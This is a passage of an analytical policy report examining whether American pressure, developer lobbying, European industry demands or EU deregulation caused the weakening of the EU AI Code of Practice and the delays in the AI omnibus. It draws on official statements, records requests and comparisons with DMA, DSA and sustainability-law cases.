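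However, they had cited the same recital to support the first draft, and it hadn't changed since. The Act made a clause with exceptions easier to defend than one without, but it didn't specify which exceptions to include or how generous to make them.

The legal argument is also too broad to explain which provisions changed. The chairs dropped six-monthly checks on safety frameworks but kept yearly ones, though the Act mentions neither. They also kept risk tiers and reporting deadlines measured in days, which have no explicit basis in the Act. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, accepts in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) that the Act limits the Code, but argues that the law "left ample margin" for stronger consumer protection.

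The limit mattered more where a draft would have imposed duties on companies that the Act largely left alone. The second draft would have required a developer to ensure that companies building on its model evaluated it as rigorously as the developer did. CSIS objected that this would in effect create a new obligation for those companies, because the Act gives them only a role in sharing information. An independent expert could have told the chairs to remove such a measure for that reason, regardless of what Google or Microsoft wanted.

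### Why the Code missed its May deadline

The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet blamed the missed deadline of 2 May 2025 on requests for a longer consultation, but the schedule was probably unrealistic in any case. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 January, and the chairs published the third draft 55 days later. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, so at the same pace the final Code would have appeared on 24 May rather than 10 July. The chairs' normal pace therefore explains about three weeks of the delay, but not the remaining period of nearly seven weeks.

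The last round was also harder than the earlier ones. The chairs could leave a question open in a draft, but not in a text that companies were about to sign and that the AI Board had to assess. They had written in all three drafts that they would need more time for consultation. Brundage, an independent researcher who was broadly positive about the text, remarked in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chairs had clearly struggled with "an insane schedule".

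Asking for more time is different from asking for weaker rules, and small organisations had also complained about short deadlines. But a longer consultation favours companies that can keep sending staff to meetings, so the extra weeks may have helped developers even if developers had no influence on the decision to grant them.

### Late standards and the high-risk delay

The missing documents for high-risk systems were harmonised standards. For example, the Act requires a company that sells recruitment software to use suitable training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A standard can specify how to look for gaps in the data, which error rates to measure and what records to keep.

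Without a technical standard, a company has to invent its own method and hope that regulators accept it. If the standard arrives a year later and differs, the company may have to repeat the work. Where the law requires an outside body to check a product, that body has no agreed test to apply. Even someone who thinks the rules are exactly strict enough therefore has a reason to postpone them.

The Commission's original proposal for the AI omnibus reflected this reasoning. The high-risk rules would have started to apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If the Commission had only wanted to give companies as much time as possible, it could have proposed those dates without the condition. Parliament and the governments then dropped the condition and made the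 latest dates fixed. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but they now get the whole delay even if the standards are ready early.

Late standards didn't force a delay. Companies can comply without using the standards, and the Act allows the Commission to write substitute specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Companies also help to write the standards, so some companies that benefited from the delay could have contributed to it.

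Late standards help explain why the omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but not the frontier ones. By November 2025 frontier developers had the Code in place of a standard, so they could no longer argue that they didn't know how to comply. But the interests of European industry would also have led to a delay for high-risk systems only, so the choice of which duties to delay doesn't support late standards over European lobbying as the explanation.

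### Is ordinary compromise just lobbying?

A sceptic could say that this "ordinary compromise" was really lobbying, since developers objected to the text and the chairs changed it in response. The chairs acknowledged this in March, when they cut the checks on safety frameworks and explained that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had complained about paperwork.

Accepting an argument because it is good is still different from accepting it because a powerful company made it. If the chairs were persuaded by the argument itself, they would have made the same change if a university had suggested it. We can't test this directly, but we can look at the reasons the chairs published and at what participants without a commercial interest thought of each change.

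Ordinary drafting explains the return to yearly framework checks fairly well. The CSIS analysis, which also called for strong European rules, had recommended fewer internal deadlines because the Act doesn't prescribe them. The chairs said they wanted to avoid paperwork that did little to reduce risk, which is a sensible reason regardless of who gives it.

Near misses are a more ambiguous case. In the first draft, the chairs included them in a detailed measure on reporting but not in the general commitment above it. In December they acknowledged the discrepancy and merely encouraged reporting near misses. Correcting an inconsistency is ordinary drafting, but the chairs chose the less demanding way to do it when they could also have added near misses to the commitment.

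Of the three changes, removing discrimination from the mandatory risks looks most like successful lobbying. Google and Microsoft had asked for it, while civil society groups objected. BEUC made the list of systemic risks one of the two main subjects of its complaint about the third draft. The chairs may still have had good reasons for the change, since they had raised the question themselves.

Participants without a commercial interest also disagreed about the overall direction. Brundage thought that the second draft reduced "both overreach and under-reach", as we would hope from a working consultation. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a paper for the German think tank cep, Küsters warned that the influence of large American companies could make the Code meaningless. He argued that the chairs had severely restricted external audits and abolished regular reassessments. The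 complaint about audits is fair if he was comparing the third draft with the first, but the second draft had covered fewer risks. The complaint about reassessments is overstated, because developers still had to reassess their frameworks every 12 months.

Experts can also want narrower rules for their own reasons. The chairs said in a statement published with the final safety chapter that they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers. They expected hundreds of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones, for instance by updating the threshold. German industry wanted a new threshold too. But the chairs also asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, which suggests they weren't trying to weaken the rules.

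The published reasons may not be the real ones, because a chair who softened a clause after a call from a company or a commissioner could have attributed the change to "stakeholder feedback". The chairs explained their changes measure by measure in the second and third drafts, but for the final chapter, where an explanation would have been most useful, they mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

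Parliamentarians claimed that provisions on public transparency had disappeared at the last minute in that last round, and the drafts allow a partial check. Under the first draft, developers would have published their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. By March, they had to publish information only "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risks. The final version is narrower still because it accepts summaries, but the chairs had introduced its main limit, the "where necessary" condition, in a public draft four months earlier.

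## What do officials and companies say caused the changes?

Officials, politicians and companies disagree about what caused the changes, and few of their statements are strong evidence for any explanation. The most revealing is from an unnamed EU official, who said in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. The Commission had reason to keep such talks quiet, so the official's statement is stronger evidence than the Commission's denials. But the official meant the plans that became the AI omnibus, not the Code of Practice, and didn't say that Washington had changed anything.

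The table lists the main statements, with what each speaker could know and why they might have said it even if it was wrong.

| Speaker | Statement | What the speaker could know | Reason to say it anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioner Virkkunen | American pressure did not cause the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | Her own reasons | Had to look independent |
| Unnamed senior EU official | Brussels was "engaging" with Washington on adjustments | Unclear | May have wanted to reassure Washington, or to embarrass colleagues |
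| AI Office official | US companies' attitude had not changed with the administration | How companies behaved while the chairs drafted the Code | Wanted the companies to sign |
| Brando Benifei, member of Parliament | There was pressure from the US | Little about the chairs' discussions | Was defending a law he had negotiated |
| US Commerce Secretary Lutnick | The EU's changes did not go far enough | What Washington had demanded | Wanted more concessions |
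| Google | The final Code was better than where it began | What it had asked for | Wanted good relations with its regulator |

### The Commission's denials

Virkkunen's clearest denial was about the AI Liability Directive, which was not one of the frontier AI rules. On the other rules, she and her colleagues mostly stated principles. Fortune reported in March 2025 that she had insisted the EU applies its technology rules fairly to companies from any country. Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera said the EU "cannot transact on human rights [or] democracy and values" to placate the US. Both commissioners could sincerely hold these principles without knowing why the chairs of the Code reworded a clause.

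Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said even less about causes in November, when reporters asked about plans to relax the Act. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said the Commission was still considering whether to delay "targeted parts" of the law and had made no formal decision. His published statement neither confirms nor denies talks with Washington. Spokespeople often answer only part of a question, so this isn't an admission that talks took place.

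Even a flat denial of American influence would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a commissioner would deny influence 99% of the time if there had been none, and 95% of the time if there had been some. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the pressure had worked should lower that to about 29% after hearing the denial.

One Commission denial that can be checked doesn't hold up well. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs who drafted the Code. Yet when campaigners said that large technology companies had better access to the drafting, the Commission replied that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels", Kroet reported. The Commission may have meant only the written comments and large meetings, which were open to everyone. But the reply was misleading if taken literally, which is a reason to be careful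 with the Commission's broader assurances.

Virkkunen's promise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is more informative than her denials. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that she said the EU would implement the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way and that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier. When the chairs published their third draft a month after the summit, they knew that the commissioner responsible for technology wanted a light Code.

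Her promise is at least as consistent with the competitiveness agenda and lobbying by developers as with American coercion. Vance attacked European regulation at the same summit, but the companies' criticism came before his speech. The promise was also too general to explain why the chairs made the assessment of discrimination optional but kept the assessment of manipulation compulsory.

### The official who spoke of "engaging" with Washington

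The Financial Times reported on 7 November 2025 that the Commission planned to pause parts of the AI Act. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act and other digital laws, as part of its wider simplification work. The Irish Times also ran the article in full, as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025).

The anonymous official's disclosure is the closest thing in the public record to a statement against interest. The Commission had said for months that it decided on its digital laws alone, and disclosing talks about changing them made that position harder to defend. Statements against interest usually deserve more weight, but this one deserves less of it because we don't know who the official was or what their interests were. They might have opposed the simplification plans and wanted to make them look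 like surrender, or they might have wanted to show Washington that Brussels was listening.

"Engaging" is also vague. It could mean that the two sides negotiated over the text, or that European officials explained their plans and heard the usual complaints. The Commission would probably have talked to Washington about a major digital law whether or not American wishes shaped the proposal, so the statement is perhaps only twice as likely if they did.

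The draft described in the article doesn't look as if it was written to satisfy the US government. The Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that break the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI, a one-year pause for providers of generative AI already on the market, and no fines for breaking the transparency rules until August 2027. The pause for generative AI would have helped American companies. But the draft also gave the AI Office a bigger role in enforcement, and the proposal published twelve days later did not change the duties of frontier developers.

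The article, often treated as evidence of American pressure, also reports other causes: intense lobbying by large technology companies, pressure from European groups, and the EU's wish to compete with the US and China. Its reporters write that EU officials were also wary of provoking the White House into retaliation. This supports the idea that the omnibus included a concession meant to avoid retaliation, but it is the reporters' summary, not a named official's account of a decision.

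Other outlets repeated the story without adding a source, so all three reports rely on one anonymous official. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) states that the agency could not immediately verify the story, and Nolan relied on the Financial Times for the remark about "engaging".

### Did companies behave differently under Trump?

In May 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final Code, an AI Office official told Kroet that US companies were "very proactive". Their attitude to the Code didn't seem to have changed with the new administration, the official said: "I did not perceive that in the process."

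The official was in a good position to notice if developers had become more aggressive after Trump took office. The remark therefore counts a little against the idea that companies used Trump's support to extract concessions they couldn't have won before. But the official also stressed how important it was that companies sign, and would have had little reason to accuse them of exploiting their government's threats. The remark also leaves open whether the US government pressured the Commission directly.

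Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati disagreed in Tech Policy Press a few weeks later, arguing that some US companies had used their refusal to sign to signal support for the US government. They cited Meta's February 2025 announcement as an example of a decision unrelated to the Code's content. Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have heard things that outsiders didn't. But he and Oueslati were arguing for a strong Code, and they offered no document showing why Meta refused.

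Both accounts could be right. Most companies may have carried on as before while Meta took a harder line, and a company could have cooperated in workshops while complaining to the US government. Records of what Meta and Google told US officials in early 2025 would be better evidence than either impression.

### Politicians and campaigners who blamed American pressure

Benifei is the best-known politician to have linked the weaker third draft to the US. He chairs the European Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, so he probably knew more than most of his colleagues about what American politicians wanted, but he was inferring a cause from the political climate. He and other lawmakers were more cautious in their letter to Virkkunen. In the passages that Fortune quoted, they asked the EU to stand firm "in the current geopolitical situation" and warned that companies with "more extreme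 political positions" could distort European elections, but they did not allege that Washington had ordered the change.

Campaigners have tended to blame the companies more than the US government. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call the digital omnibus "an early Christmas present" for Trump and his "tech oligarchs", but attribute it mainly to large technology companies, with help from the Trump administration and the European far right. When negotiators agreed on the AI omnibus in May 2026, critics again said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

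Groups that exist to expose lobbying have an obvious reason to find it. But blaming Trump alone would have drawn them more attention, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that he wasn't the only cause.

### Washington, the companies and the chairs

A claim of success by American officials would be weak evidence too, because politicians who threaten tariffs want voters to think the threats work and would take credit for a European retreat whether or not they caused it. American officials don't seem to have made such a claim about the frontier AI rules. Lutnick instead complained that the EU's digital changes were too small, but a negotiator who wants more has good reason to call the last offer inadequate. The absence of a claim is slight evidence against coercion, unless the two sides agreed to keep a concession quiet.

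Google's statement that the Code had improved is more credible than a complaint would have been, because companies that want further concessions usually say a text is still too strict. But Google made the statement after the text was final, when there was less left to bargain for. The statement also supports only the claim that the Code became lighter, not any claim about why. Google was unlikely to credit the White House in an announcement meant for Brussels, even if American pressure had helped.

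The chairs know the most about why the Code changed, but they have given few details. When Fortune asked Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, about the lawmakers' letter, she acknowledged its strong wording on the scope of the law and said the drafters looked forward to further discussion. In her published reply, she did not explain why the chairs had made assessing the risk of discrimination optional, or mention the US. Yoshua Bengio's reply to the US Mission's letter was also polite and uninformative.

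In March 2025, the chairs acknowledged that developers in particular had complained about paperwork. This is probably their most useful statement about cause. Critics were already accusing the chairs of favouring developers, so they had a reason not to single developers out. Because the statement went against their interest, it is better evidence of developers' influence than any chair's public statement is of the US government's influence. However, it only covers the checks on safety frameworks.

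### Records that would be stronger

Documents written before anyone had to defend a decision in public would be more reliable than these statements. The most useful ones would be:

| Record | What it could show | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes of the developers' workshops | Whether a clause changed after a particular objection | Participants say they never received them |
| Written comments on the drafts | Whether new wording came from one company | Hundreds in the Commission's files; a researcher has asked for them |
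| AI Office notes on changes after March 2025 | Who proposed each late cut | Not public |
| The US Mission's letter | Whether Washington asked for anything that no company had | Known only from press accounts |
| Trade officials' papers for talks with the US | Whether anyone offered softer AI rules in exchange for something | Not public |

Internal documents have provided this kind of evidence before. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, the law professor Kristina Irion obtained Commission documents while the AI Act was still going through the legislature, showing that a digital trade agreement had led the EU to restrict the power of authorities and outside auditors to inspect source code. A similar document linking a clause of the Code to American demands would be far stronger evidence than anything an official has told a newspaper.

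### What requests and complaints have produced

In December 2025 a researcher made the largest known request for records of the Code, asking for lists of participants, survey results, papers on the consultants' tasks and submissions about systemic risk. The request is on AsktheEU, a website where people publish their requests to EU institutions. The Commission missed its extended deadline and in February 2026 proposed limiting the request to 15 documents.

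The researcher objected and asked for more than 1,000 documents. They included five sets of workshop minutes, eight contract documents and progress reports, and 265 feedback forms on the third draft. Of those forms, 107 came from the working group on identifying and assessing systemic risks, so they may show where the later wording on those subjects came from. The Commission has since sent three replies with 17 attachments in total. One attachment can contain many documents, so this count doesn't show how many documents the Commission released.

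Even a complete answer to the request would mainly help to test the influence of developers and other participants, because the request doesn't cover the Commission's correspondence with the US Mission or papers from the Commission's trade department.

Those trade papers would be harder to get. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* recounts that a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission in April 2023 for its trade department's documents on the proposed AI Act. The Commission identified 14 documents. It withheld two entirely and parts of two more, partly because it thought their release could weaken the EU's position in trade negotiations. It granted wider access in September 2024, after the Act had passed and some of the talks had ended. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, accepted this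 outcome.

The Commission could give the same reason for withholding papers about the US as long as trade talks continue, so the lack of incriminating trade papers is only very weak evidence against coercion. Trade officials had contributed to work on the AI Act well before Trump returned to office, so if papers do emerge showing that they were involved in 2025, that would not be suspicious in itself, but the content of their advice would matter.

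European lobbying may also have left records. In *Meetings with Mistral AI*, Clément Pouré requested notes and emails about several of the company's meetings with commissioners and their staff. One meeting was with Industry Commissioner Stéphane Séjourné on 21 March 2025, ten days after the third draft of the Code and nine days before comments closed. Notes of what Mistral asked for at that meeting would help separate its influence from that of the American developers. Future requests may face more obstacles. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* warns that institutions could withhold entire classes of documents without giving a specific reason for each one.

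Complaints to the Ombudsman have so far revealed little about causes. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint about the consultants who had helped the AI Office with the Code. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that commercial ties should have disqualified Wavestone and Intellera, because the Commission's tender had excluded companies whose conflicting interests could harm the work. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaigners said the Commission had not responded to them. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision.

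A decision against the Commission would show that it had chosen its contractors badly, but not that a contractor had changed a clause. In another deregulation case, in November 2025, the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's decision to reopen the EU's due diligence law without climate assessments (Pacheco, 2025, *EU Ombudsman says Commission guilty of maladministration in opening up climate laws*). That finding likewise concerned how the Commission had prepared its proposal, not who had persuaded it to make one.

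Another inquiry could clarify who was responsible for the Code's wording. The European Ombudswoman opened it on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to exempt developers from some of the Act's duties to record energy use. The Commission had replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The Ombudswoman has asked the Commission to explain that position, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

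If the Commission is right about its formal powers, no commissioner could have deleted a sentence after the chairs finished. But Commission staff could suggest changes earlier. The AI Office, for example, added a box to the second draft suggesting that some of the text on systemic risk might belong in the office's own guidelines instead.

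## What do comparable cases show about the causes?

Most private records are still closed, so similar cases are the best evidence available. They suggest that the AI omnibus owed more to European demands and the EU's own cost-cutting than to American pressure. They are less helpful on the Code of Practice, because none of them involved independent experts revising a voluntary text. But the Commission's four-day delay of one fine on Google is good evidence that fear of Donald Trump could change what it did, at least briefly.

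If two sets of rules faced different pressures and only one became weaker, the difference in pressure may explain why. But any two laws differ in more than one respect, so every comparison leaves room for another explanation.

### The two branches of the AI Act

The omnibus allows a comparison within a single law, because the same institutions dealt with the rules for general-purpose models and those for high-risk systems at the same time. American developers had most at stake in the general-purpose rules, and European industry in the high-risk rules. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 12 or 16 months but left frontier developers' duties unchanged.

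CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of an American technology trade association. On the day of the Commission's proposal, it welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules but complained in *Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. It made more requests in January in its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and assessed the May deal in *AI Omnibus* (2026).

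| What CCIA Europe wanted | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A higher compute threshold for systemic risk | Refused |
| New wording on how far copyright duties reach beyond the EU | Refused |
| A delay to the high-risk rules | Granted |
| Fixed dates for that delay | Granted |
| 12 extra months to label AI-generated content | Shorter delay |
| No registration of systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Refused |

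The two requests that succeeded also had support from European companies or governments. On labelling, which matters to the makers of products like ChatGPT, lawmakers allowed less time than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to give companies until February 2027 to mark the output of existing systems, but Reuters (2026) reported a start date of 2 December 2026.

CCIA Europe's verdict of "minimal improvements" is weak evidence that American companies did worse than others, because European businesses were complaining too. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's simplification drive, and a common view was that the EU is bad at removing rules (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The complaint about the threshold is more useful because anyone can check that the number stayed the same. The European AI Forum,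 an industry group, was happier with the Commission's proposal and wrote that it contained many of the changes the group had called for (*Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies*, 2025), though lobby groups often overstate their success.

The two branches don't separate American and European interests clearly enough for this comparison. American companies sell high-risk systems too, and in December 2025 CCIA Europe called the delay "crucial". None of the eight recommendations in its January paper mentioned the compute threshold. The group may have given up on the threshold, or it may never have cared about it as much as its November complaint suggested.

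Frontier developers also had less to gain from the omnibus. When the Commission proposed it, they already had a lighter Code, and their duties had been in force for more than three months.

The AI Office's wider powers are also weaker evidence against American influence than they appear, because CCIA Europe welcomed the plan to centralise supervision there. It objected mainly to the requirement that companies have the Commission assess some systems before sale.

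Even after allowing for all this, the outcome seems two or three times as likely if European demands shaped the omnibus as it would if American demands did. A law designed around the wishes of Google or OpenAI would probably have included at least one change to the frontier duties.

### Fines under the digital services and markets laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) were the main targets of American threats, so we would expect coercion to have worked best there. The omnibus changed neither law, and the Commission continued to penalise American companies.

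| Date | Company | Law | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Apple and Meta | DMA | Fines of €500 million and €200 million |
| 5 September 2025 | Google | General competition law | Fine of €2.95 billion, four days late |
| 5 December 2025 | X | DSA | Fine of €120 million |
| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | Fine of €200 million |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | Fine of €550 million |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | DMA | Fine of €890 million, almost 16 months past the target date |
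| 30 November 2026 | Meta | DSA | No fine, in return for promised changes |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | DSA | Preliminary finding of a breach over scam adverts |

The amounts for Apple and Meta come from PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*, and those for the three DSA fines come from Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026).

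The best evidence of American influence comes from a case that falls under neither law. Competition officials had planned to fine Google over its advertising technology on 1 September 2025. They delayed the fine after senior colleagues outside the competition team raised concerns, amid fears that Trump would derail the trade deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025). Briefly's *EU antitrust regulators delay Google adtech fine*, a news summary, adds that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had asked questions about the decision. The EU was then waiting for Washington to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%.

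This was a very small anticipatory concession. An objection from inside the Commission stopped the announcement. MLex reported that a US Justice Department official had also suggested a delay, but she meant her message to be constructive and the competition commissioner's staff turned her down.

If trade officials could hold up a fine, they could presumably also have asked the AI Office to soften a clause, as the coercion explanation predicts. The press reported their intervention over Google within about a day, but no similar story has appeared about the Code, although MLex and Bloomberg followed its drafting closely. A reworded sentence is easier to hide than a missed announcement, so perhaps only one in three such interventions would have leaked. On that guess, the lack of a leak reduces the odds of a hidden intervention by a third.

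Google's DMA case took much longer. The Commission opened it on 25 March 2024 and sent Google its preliminary findings a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The DMA sets a target of 12 months for such cases, but this one took 28. Yet when the fine came, Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission "will not hesitate to use our tools".

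PPC Land, relaying the German newspaper Handelsblatt, attributes months of the delay to internal disagreement and pressure from Washington. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that EU officials denied the timing was related to trade. Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera called such cases "complicated", and regulators reportedly wanted to give Google more time to offer solutions. That explanation has some support, because Google started testing changes to its search results that the Commission considered substantial progress. American pressure and European causes could both have contributed.

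The timing of the EU's fine on Google makes it less likely that officials had delayed it out of fear of Trump. They issued it a day before the White House was due to announce new tariffs, and after the US Trade Representative had warned the EU to stop penalising American technology companies, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). The Trade Representative responded that the fine created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters, Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026) reported. Trump then promised more tariffs in retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU in retaliation* (2026).

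The Commission has also been slow to enforce the DSA. By 3 December 2026 it had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two are Chinese online shops, and X, the only American company, received the smallest fine. X's smaller fine could reflect caution towards Washington, but the cases were also quite different. AliExpress, one of the shops, had failed to control sales of dangerous products, while one of X's breaches was a misleading blue checkmark.

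The Commission had not fined X over the sexual deepfakes made with Grok by that date either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the investigation into them as a test of whether the EU can enforce the Act at all. But after the US Justice Department backed X's appeal against an existing fine, the Commission promised to defend the fine in court, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

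Many Europeans wanted the DMA enforced more strictly. More than 60 organisations signed a letter asking for this, Kirkwood reports, and the head of the German travel company GetYourGuide called for recurring fines on Google. European companies that depend on Google's search results gain from the DMA, whereas European manufacturers mostly see costs in the high-risk rules. If European interests drove the EU's decisions, we would therefore expect it to relax the high-risk rules and keep the DMA. We would expect roughly the opposite if the main cause were American government pressure, which concentrated on the DSA and DMA. The EU did relax the high-risk rules and keep the DMA, although it enforced the platform laws slowly.

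The comparison is imperfect because the EU may have given way on AI to protect these laws, and because the Commission can delay a fine, but not rewrite a law, on its own.

### The sustainability laws

The EU weakened two sustainability laws the same way it later weakened the AI Act. One law requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The other requires large companies to look for abuses such as forced labour in their supply chains and act on what they find. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken both in its first omnibus package. Parliament and the governments postponed the duties within two months, then agreed in December to exempt most of the companies the laws covered. The supply chain law's threshold, for example, rose from 1,000 employees to 5,000.

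An omnibus is normally a quick way to make minor, uncontroversial changes to several laws, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, but the Commission has used it much more ambitiously. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it proposed about a dozen such packages, in fields including defence, energy, chemicals and farming, according to Stan. This suggests a general cause, because neither Google nor a dispute about frontier models can explain why the EU simplified its rules for farmers. The AI omnibus looks like part of the same programme, even in how it postponed duties when companies said they weren't ready.

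But US officials and American companies such as ExxonMobil also campaigned against the supply chain law, one of the sustainability laws, so comparing these laws with the AI rules can't fully separate American pressure from European causes.

In the August 2025 trade statement, the EU promised to change that law's civil liability rules, but the Commission had already proposed removing the EU-wide liability rule in February. It was offering Washington something it already planned to do, though a reader of the August text alone could easily credit the Americans with the change. US officials may have made the Commission less willing to back down, but they can't have given it the idea in August.

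The farming package is a better control because the US government has little reason to care how much paperwork European farmers complete to receive subsidies. However, farm subsidies are also much less like AI, which weakens the comparison.

### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

European governments opposed strict rules for the most capable models well before Trump returned to office. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep out binding duties for foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. The three governments wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv (2023). Table.Media reported that they called this "mandatory self-regulation" and argued against introducing untested norms. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules.

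The three governments thought the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. By this reasoning, a law should cover a recruitment tool but not the model inside it. Critics answered that codes without outside checks or penalties would have little effect. A group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act could make the whole law a historic failure.

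Opposition in the EU's three largest countries to frontier AI rules therefore didn't depend on Trump's tariffs. That opposition failed, since the AI Act's duties for frontier models are binding.

The frontier duties survived in both 2023 and 2025. In 2025 European governments won a delay to the high-risk rules, which is not what they had fought for in 2023. By 2025 Germany was campaigning for industrial AI and showed much less interest in frontier models. This is a difficulty for the coercion explanation if its defenders argue that European opposition was not enough in 2023 but succeeded in 2025 once Washington had joined in.

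By 2025, Trump had returned to office, but the technical standards were also late, Draghi had published his report, and Europe had elected a new Parliament. The episode shows that European governments could want weaker frontier rules without American threats, but it is poor evidence that those governments caused the changes to the Code.

### Which causes the cases can separate

The table compares the five cases. It has no column for American companies because they wanted lighter rules in all five, so their position can't explain why the results differ. The companies may still have influenced individual clauses.

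| Rules | US government pressure | European demand for lighter rules | EU cost-cutting programme | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk AI rules, 2025–26 | Weak | Strong | Yes | Delayed |
| Frontier duties in the Act, 2025–26 | Some | Weak | Barely | Unchanged |
| DSA and DMA, 2025–26 | Strongest | Weak; many wanted firmer enforcement | No | Text unchanged, some decisions late |
| Sustainability laws, 2025–26 | Some | Strong | Yes | Cut heavily |
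| Foundation model rules, 2023 | No tariff threats | Strong in three governments | Just beginning | Became binding |

The EU weakened its laws in the two cases where European demand was strong and the cost-cutting programme was under way, but left the text unchanged where American pressure was greatest. These cases are evidence against the idea that American threats alone were enough to make the EU rewrite a law.

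The comparable cases can't separate the effect of European lobbying from that of the competitiveness agenda, because both were present each time the EU weakened its laws. The 2023 episode comes closest to lobbying without the agenda, and the lobbying failed, which suggests that the agenda mattered. But that is a single case, and it involved passing a new law rather than relaxing an existing one. The cases also can't rule out that American pressure and European causes worked together. There was at least a little American pressure both times the EU weakened its laws, and it could have made hesitant officials more willing to act.

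The fines on Google are the closest comparison for the Code, because the Commission could decide on them without a vote in Parliament. Fear of Trump delayed one fine by four days and may have delayed the other by months, but Google had to pay both unless it won an appeal. Softening a few sentences in a draft would have been much easier for the Commission than abandoning a fine, and fewer people would have noticed, so it is still possible that the Commission made a small concession of that kind in the Code.
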